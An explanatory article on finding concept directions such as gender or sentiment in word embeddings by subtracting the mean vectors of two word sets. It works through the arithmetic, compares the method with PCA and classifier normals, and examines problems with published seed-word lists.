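# Finding concept directions in embeddings by subtracting the means of two word sets

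## Words as vectors, and the idea of a concept direction

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that gives the word's position in a space of many dimensions, often 300. Words that people use in similar ways tend to lie near each other. In *GloVe*, a collection of embeddings from the Stanford NLP Group, the nearest neighbours of "frog" include "toad", "lizard" and "rana", a genus of frogs.

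A broader concept such as gender or pleasantness may correspond to a direction in the space, like north on a map, rather than a single point. A simple way to look for this direction is to choose two opposed sets of words, average the vectors in each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a concept direction, and the position of any other word along it is that word's score. Researchers have used such scores to rank occupations by their association with women or men, to build lists of positive and negative words, and to compare how online communities use the same word. Showing that the direction represents the intended concept is much harder than calculating it, which takes only a few lines of code.

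### The arithmetic

The operations work the same way on two numbers as on 300. Take the vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). Each can be pictured as an arrow from the origin, (0, 0), to the point with those coordinates. Subtracting each coordinate of a from the matching coordinate of b gives b − a = (1, −1), the step from a to b.

The **length** of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The length of a is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the length of b is also 5. Dividing a vector by its length gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction, so a becomes (0.6, 0.8).

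The **dot product** multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so a · b = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. It is zero for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and negative for vectors more than a right angle apart. Because the dot product grows with the vectors' lengths, people compare directions alone using **cosine similarity**, which is the dot product divided by both lengths. For a and b that is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Opposite directions give −1.

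The dot product of a vector with a vector of length one also measures how far the first extends in the direction of the second. The dot product of b with (0.6, 0.8) is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so b extends 4.8 units in the direction of a. When the vector of length one is a concept direction, its dot product with a word's vector is the word's projection score.

The **mean** of several vectors averages each coordinate separately, so the mean of a and b is (3.5, 3.5). The class mean of a word set is the mean of its words' vectors. A **subspace** is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space that passes through the origin. All multiples of (3, 4), such as (6, 8) and (−3, −4), form a one-dimensional subspace.

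### How text becomes vectors

Methods for learning embeddings assume that the words around a word carry information about its meaning. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, used this assumption to learn vectors by predicting words, a method that became known as word2vec. One version predicts a missing word from the four words before it and the four after it. The other version, skip-gram, predicts a word's neighbours up to ten places away, sampling the distant ones less often. After each prediction, the program adjusts the numbers in the vectors slightly to make the words that actually occurred more probable. It repeats this across a corpus that may contain billions of words. "Coffee" and "tea" both occur near "cup" and "drink", so their vectors end up close together without anyone supplying a definition of either word.

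GloVe starts from counts. The program tabulates how often each word occurs near each other word, then looks for vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the co-occurrence probabilities. (Strictly, each word has a second vector for its role as a neighbour.) The Stanford NLP Group uses "ice" and "steam" to explain why differences between such vectors should carry meaning. If the fit is good, then

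ice · solid ≈ log P(solid near ice)

steam · solid ≈ log P(solid near steam)

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

(ice − steam) · solid ≈ log [P(solid near ice) / P(solid near steam)].

"Solid" is more common near "ice" than near "steam", so the result is positive. For "gas" it is negative. It is close to zero for "water", which is common near both words, and for "fashion", which is rare near both. The vector ice − steam cancels what the two words share and keeps what distinguishes them. Subtracting one class mean from another relies on the same cancellation.

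Both methods produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. The bank of a river and the bank that holds deposits share a vector, and so do the present and past tenses of "read", as Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019). Contextual embeddings separate such uses. A language model, such as Google's BERT (2018) or the large language models that followed it, processes the whole sentence and computes a vector for each word as it occurs there. "Bank" therefore has no vector until someone chooses a sentence for it.

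Most of the research on concept directions in words dates from 2013 to 2024 and used static embeddings, which remain in use. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new ones by counting how often words occur within ten places of each other. They gave low-resource settings, low computing requirements and work on interpretability as reasons to keep using static embeddings. They also wanted a newer vocabulary, since the 2014 GloVe vectors have no entry for words such as "covid". An embedding reflects how words were used in a particular body of text at a particular time, and so does any direction computed from it.

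### Why one coordinate is not enough

Nothing in the training of word vectors puts gender in a single coordinate, such as the 112th. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) explains why. The training objectives of word2vec and GloVe depend on the table of word vectors, V, and the table of neighbour vectors, U, only through their product UV. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix C and undo the change in the neighbour vectors, the product stays the same, since UC⁻¹CV = UV. The new vectors therefore fit the text exactly as well as the old ones. For example, rotating the whole space changes the words' coordinates but preserves all lengths and angles.

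An invented example with four words shows the effect. The gender direction here is woman − man, scaled to length one.

| Word | Coordinates | The same space rotated by 45° | Score on the gender direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (4, 2) | (1.4, 4.2) | −1.4 |
| woman | (2, 4) | (−1.4, 4.2) | 1.4 |
| king | (7, 5) | (1.4, 8.5) | −1.4 |
| queen | (5, 7) | (−1.4, 8.5) | 1.4 |

In the original coordinates, the second number reflects both gender and royalty. It is higher for "woman" than for "man", but higher still for "king", because royalty raises both numbers. Only a combination of the two coordinates separates the women from the men, whereas after the rotation the first number is enough. Each word's score along the gender direction is the same before and after the rotation, so it is safer to look for a direction than for a single coordinate.

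Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, rotate a word space, without losing information, until a chosen concept has its own coordinate. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) also recommends rotation, because positive words may well have similar embeddings even though no single coordinate is likely to describe positive sentiment.

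Stretching the space also leaves the training objective unchanged, but it changes the cosines between word vectors. Carrington and colleagues therefore conclude that some embeddings may perform better than others partly because of which solution training happened to reach among many that satisfy the objective equally well. In practice, the coordinates do have some structure. The Stanford NLP Group reports visible bands across GloVe's coordinates that vary with word frequency, and doubts that the bands have a linguistic origin.

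### From rating scales to word sets

Researchers were locating meanings between opposed words before embeddings existed. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) described the semantic differential, in which participants rate a concept such as FATHER on seven-point scales such as happy–sad, hard–soft and slow–fast. The psychologists assumed a "semantic space" in which each pair of adjectives is a straight line through the origin and each concept is a point. A concept's position on a scale is its projection onto that line. Concept directions in embeddings use the same geometry, but the points come from text instead of human judgments.

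In their first large analysis, 100 students rated 20 concepts, among them LADY, BOULDER and TORNADO, on 50 scales. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements. Evaluation (good–bad) accounted for about 34 per cent of the variance in the ratings, potency (strong–weak) for 8 per cent and activity (fast–slow) for 6 per cent. About half of the variance remained unexplained. Evaluation's lead is partly due to the choice of scales, since the researchers took most of them from the adjectives that students produced most readily, and nearly half of the 50 most common were evaluative. Some scales also mixed factors. Ferocious–peaceful, for example, reflected evaluation at least as much as activity. So even when people did the rating, a line between two opposites could measure something other than what its endpoints name.

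*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) applied the idea to text. Its vectors came from a recurrent neural network, an earlier kind of language model that takes in text word by word, not from word2vec. The paper found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same offset, so apple − apples is close to car − cars. It also reported that king − man + woman gives a vector very close to queen. The sum is exact in the invented example above, (7, 5) − (4, 2) + (2, 4) = (5, 7), but much rougher with real vectors. The paper's best vectors answered about 40 per cent of 8,000 grammatical analogies correctly, while guessing would have got almost none right.

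The queen example also depends on a convention that popular accounts often omit: the usual search for the nearest word excludes the three words in the question. When Nissim and colleagues allowed those words as answers, accuracy on a standard analogy test fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The program mostly returned the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king", because the offset was too small to make any other word the nearest. Earlier work they cite suggests that even the successes may depend more on which words happen to be neighbours than on the offset. The analogy made directions famous, but it is weak evidence that gender is a constant offset throughout the space.

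Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, a blog post for scholars in the digital humanities, used an offset as a measuring scale instead. He trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers, computed she − he, and compared every word with the result. "Ditzy" and "flighty" were towards the "she" end of the scale, and "jerk" was towards the "he" end. He then used small word sets, contrasting "good" and "best" with "bad" and "worst", and six female words with seven male ones (which include "herself", apparently by mistake). When he removed gender differences from every vector, "guy" rose from 1,826th to about sixth among the words nearest to "she".

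A year later, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) brought gender directions to a wide audience in machine learning. It derived its direction from matched pairs such as she–he and mother–father, and acknowledged Schmidt's earlier, independent work. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé. The analogy in the title depends on excluding the question's own words from the possible answers. When Nissim and colleagues allowed those words, the standard method answered "computer programmer". The ranking of occupations does not have this weakness, because calculating a projection score does not involve searching for a nearest word.

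Names are harder to pair than pronouns, because "John" has no obvious female partner in the way that "he" has "she". In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) tried to find a gender direction from the ten most common unambiguous male names and the ten most common female ones. They first paired the names at random, but judged the result imprecise because the names are not opposites as "he" and "she" are. They then averaged each set and subtracted one mean from the other. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the resulting direction had a dot product of 0.809 with the one from gendered word pairs. Both directions have length one, so this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 36 degrees. Two random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The two methods therefore found similar but not identical directions, and names carry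 associations with age and ethnicity that pronouns lack.

Seven months earlier, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) had already published the same formula in *SemAxis*, for any two unpaired sets of opposed words, whether or not the sets were equal in size. They used it to build 732 semantic axes from pairs of antonyms. They did not claim to have invented such axes. Their contribution was to show how well this simple method could work. It scored higher than three more elaborate methods on a test of positive and negative words in standard English.

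Two lists of words drawn at random will almost certainly have different means, and subtracting one mean from the other gives a direction as well defined as the one for gender. A user of the method therefore has to know how to compute the direction, what the computation assumes about how a concept is represented in the space, and how to tell whether the result is meaningful.

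## Computing the direction, and how other methods differ

For two word sets A and B with class means m_A and m_B, the concept direction is

v = (m_A − m_B) / ‖m_A − m_B‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The calculation involves no training and has no settings to tune. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for locating concepts inside language models, includes the same difference of means under the name DiffMean. The formula does leave two decisions to the user: whether to scale the word vectors to length one before averaging them, and which score should count as zero. Either decision can move a word from one side of the scale to the other.

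### The steps, with an example

1. Look up the vector of every word in both sets. Drop or replace any word that the embedding lacks.
2. Decide whether to scale each vector to length one.
3. Average each set to get the two class means.
4. Subtract one class mean from the other. The pole whose mean comes first will get the higher scores.
5. Divide the difference by its length.
6. Choose a zero point.
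7. Take the dot product of each new word's vector with the direction, and subtract the score of the zero point.

Suppose an embedding has three dimensions, with "he" at (4, 3, 2), "man" at (2, 1, 2), "she" at (0, 2, −1) and "woman" at (0, 2, −3). If we don't scale the word vectors first, the mean of the two male words is (3, 2, 2) and the mean of the two female words is (0, 2, −2). The male mean minus the female mean is (3, 0, 4). Its length is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The second coordinate is 0 because both means have a 2 there, even though "he" and "man" differ in that coordinate.

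A new word at (1, 1, −1) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2, which is on the female side of zero. A word at (3, 1, 1) scores 2.6, which is well on the male side. The two class means score 3.4 and −1.6, so the midpoint between them, (1.5, 2, 0), scores 0.9. A word at (1, 1, 0) scores 0.6, which is slightly on the male side of zero but 0.3 below the midpoint, on the female side.

| Word | Vector | Score from the origin | Score from the midpoint |
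|---|---|---|---|
| he | (4, 3, 2) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| man | (2, 1, 2) | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| she | (0, 2, −1) | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| woman | (0, 2, −3) | −2.4 | −3.3 |
| first new word | (1, 1, −1) | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| second new word | (3, 1, 1) | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| third new word | (1, 1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.3 |

### Choosing the zero point

The simplest zero point is the origin, since it involves no subtraction. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, a guide for social scientists, note that researchers commonly count any cosine above zero as a positive classification. They also describe a word with a cosine of zero as equally distant from both poles, which is true only if the two pole vectors have the same length.

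In general, a word scores above the midpoint when it lies nearer to the first class mean than to the second. It scores above the origin when its dot product with the first class mean is the larger of the two. The score of the midpoint is

(‖m_A‖² − ‖m_B‖²) / (2‖m_A − m_B‖),

which is (17 − 8) / 10 = 0.9 in the example. If the class means have the same length, the midpoint scores zero and the two conventions agree.

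Bolukbasi and colleagues found this problem in their word2vec vectors. "Male" and "female" both fell on the female side of the origin, although "female" was further over, so using the origin as the boundary would have labelled "male" as female. They speculated that phrases such as "male nurse" might be responsible. Dev and Phillips avoided this problem in one of their methods by measuring each word's score from the average of all the pair means. For matched pairs, that point is the midpoint of the two class means.

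Changing the zero point subtracts the same number from every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking of words or the gap between two words. It matters when someone counts how many occupations are "female", or averages the absolute values of the scores. A threshold can also be based on the vocabulary. In a test of words for the senses, Stoltz and colleagues counted a word as a match only if its cosine was among the top 30 per cent for the two million words in the embedding.

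### Whether to scale the vectors first

Without scaling, a long vector pulls its class mean further than a short one. In the example, "he" has a length of about 5.4 and "man" a length of 3, so "he" has more influence on the male mean. Scaling all four vectors to length one gives each word the same influence and changes the direction to (0.51, −0.20, 0.84), about 13 degrees from the original. The midpoint then scores only 0.01, so it hardly matters whether the origin or the midpoint is the zero point. But the third new word, also scaled, now scores about 0.2 from either zero point, which puts it on the male side.

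Papers differ on whether to scale word vectors to length one before computing the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled all of theirs. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) did the same in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* to make three kinds of embedding comparable. Dev and Phillips advise against scaling, arguing that a vector's length carries information about how trustworthy that word's embedding is, but they do not compare directions computed with and without it. A conclusion that depends on this choice is fragile, and computing the direction both ways to check takes little effort.

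Scaling all word vectors to length one also makes the score easier to interpret. *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for the software package Responsibly, shows that a word's dot product with m_A − m_B then equals its average cosine similarity with the words in A minus its average cosine similarity with the words in B. The projection score is this difference divided by the length of m_A − m_B, so it ranks words in the same order.

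The same page describes a variant that scales the sum of each set to length one, subtracts, and scales again. It treats the result as the same direction up to a constant factor, but this is true only if the two sums had equal lengths before scaling. In the worked example, scaling the two class means before subtracting them turns the direction by about 11 degrees. When a paper reports "normalized" vectors, this may mean that the word vectors, the class means, the final difference or some combination of these were scaled. Only scaling the final difference always leaves the direction unchanged.

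Scaling also matters when scoring new words. In the example, a word at (6, 8, 0) has a projection score of 3.6 on the original direction, higher than the 2.6 of the word at (3, 1, 1). But its cosine with the direction is only 0.36, compared with 0.78 for the other word, because most of its length lies in other directions. Dev and Phillips noticed that some of the words with the most extreme projection scores had no obvious connection with gender, and suggested that these may be long vectors with some component in the gender direction. Cosine similarity removes this effect, but it also discards the length altogether.

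### When the words come in pairs

Many studies start with matched pairs such as he–she and man–woman, compute the offset for each pair and average the offsets. Stoltz and colleagues call this the "paired" method and the difference of means the "pooled" method, and expect their results to be similar or identical. For n pairs they are always identical, because

(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/n) Σ bᵢ.

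In the example, he − she is (4, 1, 3) and man − woman is (2, −1, 5). Their average, (3, 0, 4), is the difference of means. Pairing "he" with "woman" and "man" with "she" gives different offsets, (4, 1, 5) and (2, −1, 3), but the same average, so the pairing has no effect on the direction. Results about averaged offsets therefore also apply to the difference of means if each word occurs in exactly one pair and the offsets are not rescaled before averaging.

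Thinking in pairs can still help a user choose words, although the pairing doesn't affect the calculation once the sets are complete. If "king" is in the male set but "queen" isn't in the female set, "king" adds royalty to the male mean. Including both words cancels the royalty when one mean is subtracted from the other.

The average offset is also the best single vector, in the least-squares sense, for moving every word in B towards its partner in A. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) prove this for the internal vectors of a language model, but the argument works for any pairs of vectors because a mean minimises squared distance. The result does not guarantee that any particular word lands near its partner. It also concerns only the words in the list, so it cannot show that the direction represents gender elsewhere in the space.

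### Three other ways to find a direction

Researchers also use the top principal component of the pair offsets, the top principal component of a single list, and the normal of a linear classifier. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the top component, which is the line along which a set of vectors varies most. The normal of a classifier is the vector perpendicular to the boundary it draws between two classes. The table shows each method applied to the unscaled vectors for "he", "man", "she" and "woman" from the example.

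| Method | What it needs | Direction in the example | Angle from the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Two sets, of any sizes | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | 0° |
| Top component of pair offsets | Matched pairs | (0.59, −0.01, 0.81) | 1° |
| Top component of a single list | One list, with no division into poles | (0.60, 0.05, 0.80) | 3° |
| Normal of a linear classifier | Two sets, of any sizes, and a choice of classifier | (0.53, −0.27, 0.80) | 16° |

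These small angles come from an invented example in which gender is the main difference among the words. The methods differ much more on other examples.

### The top component of pair offsets

Bolukbasi and colleagues computed their gender direction from ten word pairs. Their published algorithm subtracts each pair's mean from both of its word vectors, then applies PCA to the results. After the subtraction, each pair consists of half the difference between its two word vectors and the negative of that half. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) proves that this is PCA in the strict sense, because the resulting vectors average to zero. The top component is the line through the origin that best fits the differences.

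The connection with the difference of means becomes clear if we take any candidate direction u of length one and measure how far each offset dᵢ extends along it. The average of the squares splits into two parts:

mean of (u · dᵢ)² = (u · d̄)² + variance of (u · dᵢ),

where d̄ is the average offset. The difference of means gives the direction that maximises the first part. Paired PCA maximises the sum of both. If the offsets are nearly parallel, the first part dominates and the two methods agree. If the offsets vary a lot, paired PCA may follow the variation instead. Two offsets of (1, 4) and (1, −4), for example, have an average of (1, 0), but their top component is (0, 1), at right angles to it.

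Real gender offsets are only partly parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one component accounted for most of the variance in their ten offsets, far more than in ten random vectors. They explain that the offsets are not parallel because different pairs carry different associations, some words have extra meanings (one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it), and word counts from any finite text are noisy. Kresin and colleagues, who applied paired PCA to GloVe, word2vec and fastText, report that the first component captured only about 48 per cent of the variance, the first five nearly 80 per cent and the first ten over 93 per cent.

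The main advantage of paired PCA is that this breakdown indicates whether one direction is an adequate summary and supplies further directions if it is not, whereas subtracting two means always gives exactly one. But a dominant component is weak evidence that the pairs share the intended concept. Dev and Phillips found that the first component for ten gendered pairs was almost twice as large as the second. When they replaced one word in each pair with a random word, giving pairs such as chair–woman, the first component still stood out, though less sharply. It did not stand out for pairs of two random words.

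PCA software usually subtracts the mean from its input automatically. In paired PCA the input is the pair offsets, so this step removes what they have in common, a problem that averaging avoids. In the worked example, subtracting the average offset (3, 0, 4) leaves (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the top component is then a line 83 degrees away from the difference of means. Im and Li point out the extreme case, in which all offsets are the same. Averaging recovers the shared offset exactly, but PCA can't find it because subtracting the mean leaves no variation.

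Several methods avoid this problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues centred each word on its pair's mean. Dev and Phillips take the leading singular vector of the offsets, which gives the best-fitting line through the origin without subtracting any mean. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each offset by +1 or −1 at random before applying PCA. Reversing an offset leaves it on the same line, and with many pairs the random signs bring the average close to zero, so subtracting the mean changes little.

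The sign of a direction found with PCA also has to be checked, because PCA finds a line without determining which end is positive. The software framework *EasySteer* (2025) compares the average scores of the positive and negative examples, and reverses the direction if the positive examples score lower. A difference of means doesn't need this check, because the order of subtraction sets the sign.

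### The top component of a single list

In *VERB* (2021), a visualisation tool for word vectors, Rathore, Dev and colleagues illustrate the single-list method with "man", "woman", "brother", "sister", "he" and "she". The method does not use information about which words are male and which are female, so it finds the gender direction only if gender is the largest source of variation in the list.

The earlier two-dimensional example, with "man" at (4, 2), "woman" at (2, 4), "king" at (7, 5) and "queen" at (5, 7), shows how this can fail. The top component of this list is (0.71, 0.71), which separates the royal words from the common ones and is perpendicular to the gender direction. Subtracting the male mean from the female mean uses the gender labels, which PCA on a single list does not, and gives (−2, 2). This is exactly the gender direction because each set contains one royal word and one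 common word.

Replacing every word with its class mean before applying PCA would restore this information. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) proves a version of this for conceptors, which are matrices that keep some directions of a space and shrink others. A conceptor fitted to just the two means, after subtracting their midpoint, keeps only the direction between them. One fitted to all the examples keeps other directions too, unless the variation within each class also lies along that direction.

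The single-list method has an advantage for concepts with no obvious opposite. "Occupation" and "nationality", for example, are topics rather than scales, so there is no natural second set to subtract. Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023) concede in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization* that their method is slightly less general because it relies on two opposed sets. They also note that a direction between a male and a female mean treats gender as binary.

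Concepts with several categories can also use class means. In Stoltz and colleagues' example of religion, a user can subtract the mean of the non-Christian sets from the Christian mean, then repeat the calculation for each other religion. This gives one direction per religion, but each calculation combines all the other religions into one group.

### The normal of a linear classifier

A linear classifier separates two sets with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. One common linear classifier is the linear support vector machine (SVM), which in its basic form puts the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the sets. In the worked example, the nearest male and female words are "man" and "she", and these two alone determine the boundary. Its normal has the direction of man − she, or (2, −1, 3). Moving "he" out to (8, 7, 2) would not change the normal,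 but it would change the difference of means to (5, 2, 4).

A classifier is therefore fitted to separate the two sets, while a difference of means describes how their averages differ. If words spread around their class means more in some directions than in others, the normal to the classifier's boundary also tends to tilt away from the directions of greatest spread. The classifier may be better for sorting new words into male and female, while the difference of means is a reasonable choice for finding what changes on average from one set to the other.

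Small word sets also leave a classifier with many flat boundaries that separate them perfectly, and its settings determine which one it finds. With 20 words in 300 dimensions, perfect separation is nearly always possible, even if the words are assigned to the two sets at random. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) report in *Navigating Neural Space* that classifier normals are sensitive to such settings and to random seeds, particularly when data are scarce. Subtracting the means requires no settings or seeds, but the result still depends on which words are sampled.

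The difference of means does not stabilize faster than classifier directions as the sample grows, either. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies directions that contrast a fixed set of concept examples with N random examples. The total variance of the difference of means is the total variance of the random examples divided by N, so doubling N halves it. The variance for the paper's two classifiers shrinks at the same rate. This analysis assumes independent random draws, but seed words are picked by hand. Aboagye and colleagues similarly object to treating words as a statistical sample, calling each word in some sense irreplaceable.

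### How the methods compare in practice

Dev and Phillips come closest to a direct comparison. They computed one direction from names by subtracting means and another from gendered pairs by taking the leading singular vector of the pair offsets. The dot product of the two directions was 0.809, which is an angle of about 36 degrees. Both the words and the method changed, so this does not measure the effect of either one alone. The figure also comes from only twenty names and one embedding. Dev and Phillips say that other datasets gave similarly large values but do not report them. They meant the names to be unambiguous, but "Victoria", "Carolina" and "Jackson" are also places.

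Rathore and colleagues compared three of the four methods. They used each to find a gender direction from male and female names, removed that direction from the word vectors by linear projection, and measured how much gender association remained. They left out paired PCA because the names had no natural partners. One test, WEAT, measured how strongly male and female words were associated with adjectives such as "strong" and "pretty". Another, the Embedding Coherence Test, checked whether ranking occupations by similarity to the male mean and to the female mean gave the same order. A third counted how often a language system correctly classified paired sentences, such as one about a doctor and the same sentence about a man, as neither implying nor contradicting each other.

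| Direction removed | WEAT (0 is best) | Coherence (1 is best) | Correct neutral judgments (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.587 | 0.773 | 0.297 |
| Top component of a single list | 1.170 | 0.905 | 0.346 |
| Difference of means | 1.102 | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| Classifier normal | 0.951 | 0.872 | 0.383 |

The difference of means did better than the single-list component on all three tests. It did clearly worse than the classifier normal on WEAT, slightly worse on the sentence test, and better on coherence. But the coherence test compares a male mean with a female mean, which favours a method based on means. According to the paper, the difference of means would get a perfect score if the same words defined the direction and the test. The comparison covers one concept and gives no margins of error, so a gap as small as that between 0.379 and 0.383 is weak evidence that one method is better.

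The paper then improved on all three by shifting the two class means, within the range of each word set, to reduce a WEAT score. Removing the resulting direction gave 0.902 on WEAT, 0.966 on coherence and 0.386 on the sentence test. The WEAT used for this adjustment had different word lists from the one used for evaluation. Simple averages of these names were therefore not the best representatives of their sets for this purpose, although the procedure is more complex than the original formula and needs four more word lists for the WEAT score.

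Aboagye and colleagues report that classifier normals and the top component of the two sets combined were "less reliable" than the difference of means. They say this in a single sentence, without figures, in a paper about something else, and it is hard to reconcile with the classifier normal's strong results in *VERB*. The three papers that provide the evidence from word vectors also share an author, Jeff Phillips, so that evidence is less independent than it might seem.

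Larger comparisons come from outside word embeddings. Pahde and colleagues added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared each image with and without the feature to see which way its internal representation moved in image-recognition networks. On three datasets, and in every convolutional layer of the network they examined, the difference of means was closer to this known direction than the SVM normal was, although the SVM normal separated the two groups of images better. This supports the distinction between describing a change and sorting examples, but the known direction is itself based on offsets between matched images, which is close to what a difference of means estimates.

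Im and Li compared the average offset with two forms of PCA and a classifier inside a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They added each vector to the model's internal representations and measured whether its answers to multiple-choice questions shifted towards a target behaviour. The average offset had the highest accuracy on all seven datasets. On questions about refusing requests, it reached 90 per cent, compared with 80 for the classifier and 64 and 66 for the two forms of PCA. In plots of a similar dataset, about accepting correction, the positive and negative examples differed along a line almost perpendicular to the PCA direction. However, the methods produced vectors of different lengths, and the length of an added vector affects the model's answers. Im and Li partly corrected for this by choosing the best of six multipliers for each method. Scoring words on a concept direction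 involves no such adjustment, because every direction has length one.

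## Choosing and checking the two word sets

The choice of words can matter more than the choice of formula. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions for gender in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They found close agreement on which professions were on the female side when they switched between two similar formulas but kept the same word pair, such as "she" and "he". Agreement was much weaker when they kept the formula and switched to another pair, such as "woman" and "man". A word list is therefore worth checking before use, even if it comes from a well-known paper.

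### Where word sets come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word sets from 18 highly cited works on measuring bias in text and traced the origin of each set where they could. Several of the works drew on more than one source.

| Source | Works, out of 18 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus under study | 7 | Unintended words get in unless someone edits the list |
| Earlier papers on bias | 7 | A word may be rare, or mean something else, in the new corpus |
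| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers may trust a respected list without checking it |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 | The list depends on the researchers noticing their own biases |
| Dictionaries and word lists for sentiment | 3 | A list that works in one domain may fail in another |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes become part of the definition |
| Government population data | 2 | The data are mostly American, and they reduce a group to a category or a list of names |

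Word lists approved by crowd workers can still contain stereotypes. One such list, for ugliness, includes "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled". Another, for domestic work, includes "mom", "mum" and "nanny", so a researcher who used it to test whether a corpus links housework with women would partly be comparing words for women with other words for women.

Crowd workers can catch errors in word pairs taken from a database. For their 732 axes, An and colleagues took pairs listed as antonyms in ConceptNet, a public database of relations between words, and asked crowd workers whether the two words in each pair had opposite meanings. Most workers rejected pairs such as 5–3 and have–has.

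Another way to build a set is to start with one word and add its nearest neighbours in the embedding. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, point out that this can add words related to the wrong sense. If "green" is meant as the opposite of "experienced", its neighbours include "red", because the vector mostly reflects the colour. They instead took their antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists the senses of a word separately.

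### What the standard lists contain

Many studies reuse the word lists that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017 with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Its pleasant and unpleasant words come from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair one concept with another.

| List | Words |
|---|---|
| Male (all 8) | brother, father, uncle, grandfather, son, he, his, him |
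| Female (all 8) | sister, mother, aunt, grandmother, daughter, she, hers, her |
| Pleasant (10 of 25) | love, peace, happy, laughter, gift, family, diamond, diploma, honor, vacation |
| Unpleasant (10 of 25) | hatred, murder, filth, poison, crash, divorce, poverty, cancer, jail, ugly |

Even gendered pronouns do not match one to one. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", while "his" corresponds to both "her" and "hers". A static embedding also combines all of a word's meanings in one vector. "Father" can mean a priest, and "sister" a nun. "Diamond" can mean a gem, a suit of cards or a baseball field, and "crash" can refer to a market or a computer as well as a car.

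Other words on the lists have a clear meaning but bring in a second subject. Antoniak and Mimno give the example of "cancer", which some corpora may mention more often with certain groups. "Family" is on both the pleasant list and WEAT's list for family life, so measuring how closely the two lists are associated partly compares the word with itself.

Word pairs chosen to capture gender can also differ in other ways. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs for gender, including gal–guy and Mary–John. "Gal" is informal and dated, whereas "guy" is an everyday word whose plural often refers to mixed groups. In text about religion, "Mary" is usually one particular person. The much longer paired lists from Zhao and colleagues (2018) match "spinster" with the far less dismissive "bachelor", and "governesses" with "governors", who do a different job.

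Published lists also contain duplicates, which give the repeated words extra weight in the class mean. *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings* (James and Alvarez-Melis, 2019) includes extended male and female lists for WEAT in which "uncle" and "aunt" each appear twice. Converting a list to lower case can create more duplicates. After conversion, one published list for Asian identity consists of "asian" three times, "asia" twice and "china" once.

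### One label, six lists

To test whether such details affect results, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether reviews of some kinds of books portray women more negatively than reviews of others. They trained word2vec on Goodreads reviews, 197,000 of romances and 136,000 of history and biography. They then averaged the vectors of the unpleasant words and measured the cosine similarity between this average and six published lists of female words.

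The six lists gave consistent results in the romance reviews, but their results varied widely in the history and biography reviews. With some lists the two genres did not differ significantly, and with others they differed a lot, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper the list came from. The researchers found similar variation in the much larger Google News embedding.

Some of this variation obviously arises because the six lists do not all represent the same concept. One consists of stereotyped occupations, such as "nanny", "socialite" and "receptionist", and has no word that means a woman. Another includes "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman". The other four consist mainly of pronouns, family words and general words such as "girl". The experiment therefore combines the problem of lists that sample the same concept differently with the problem of lists that put different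 concepts under one label, which can be caught just by reading the lists.

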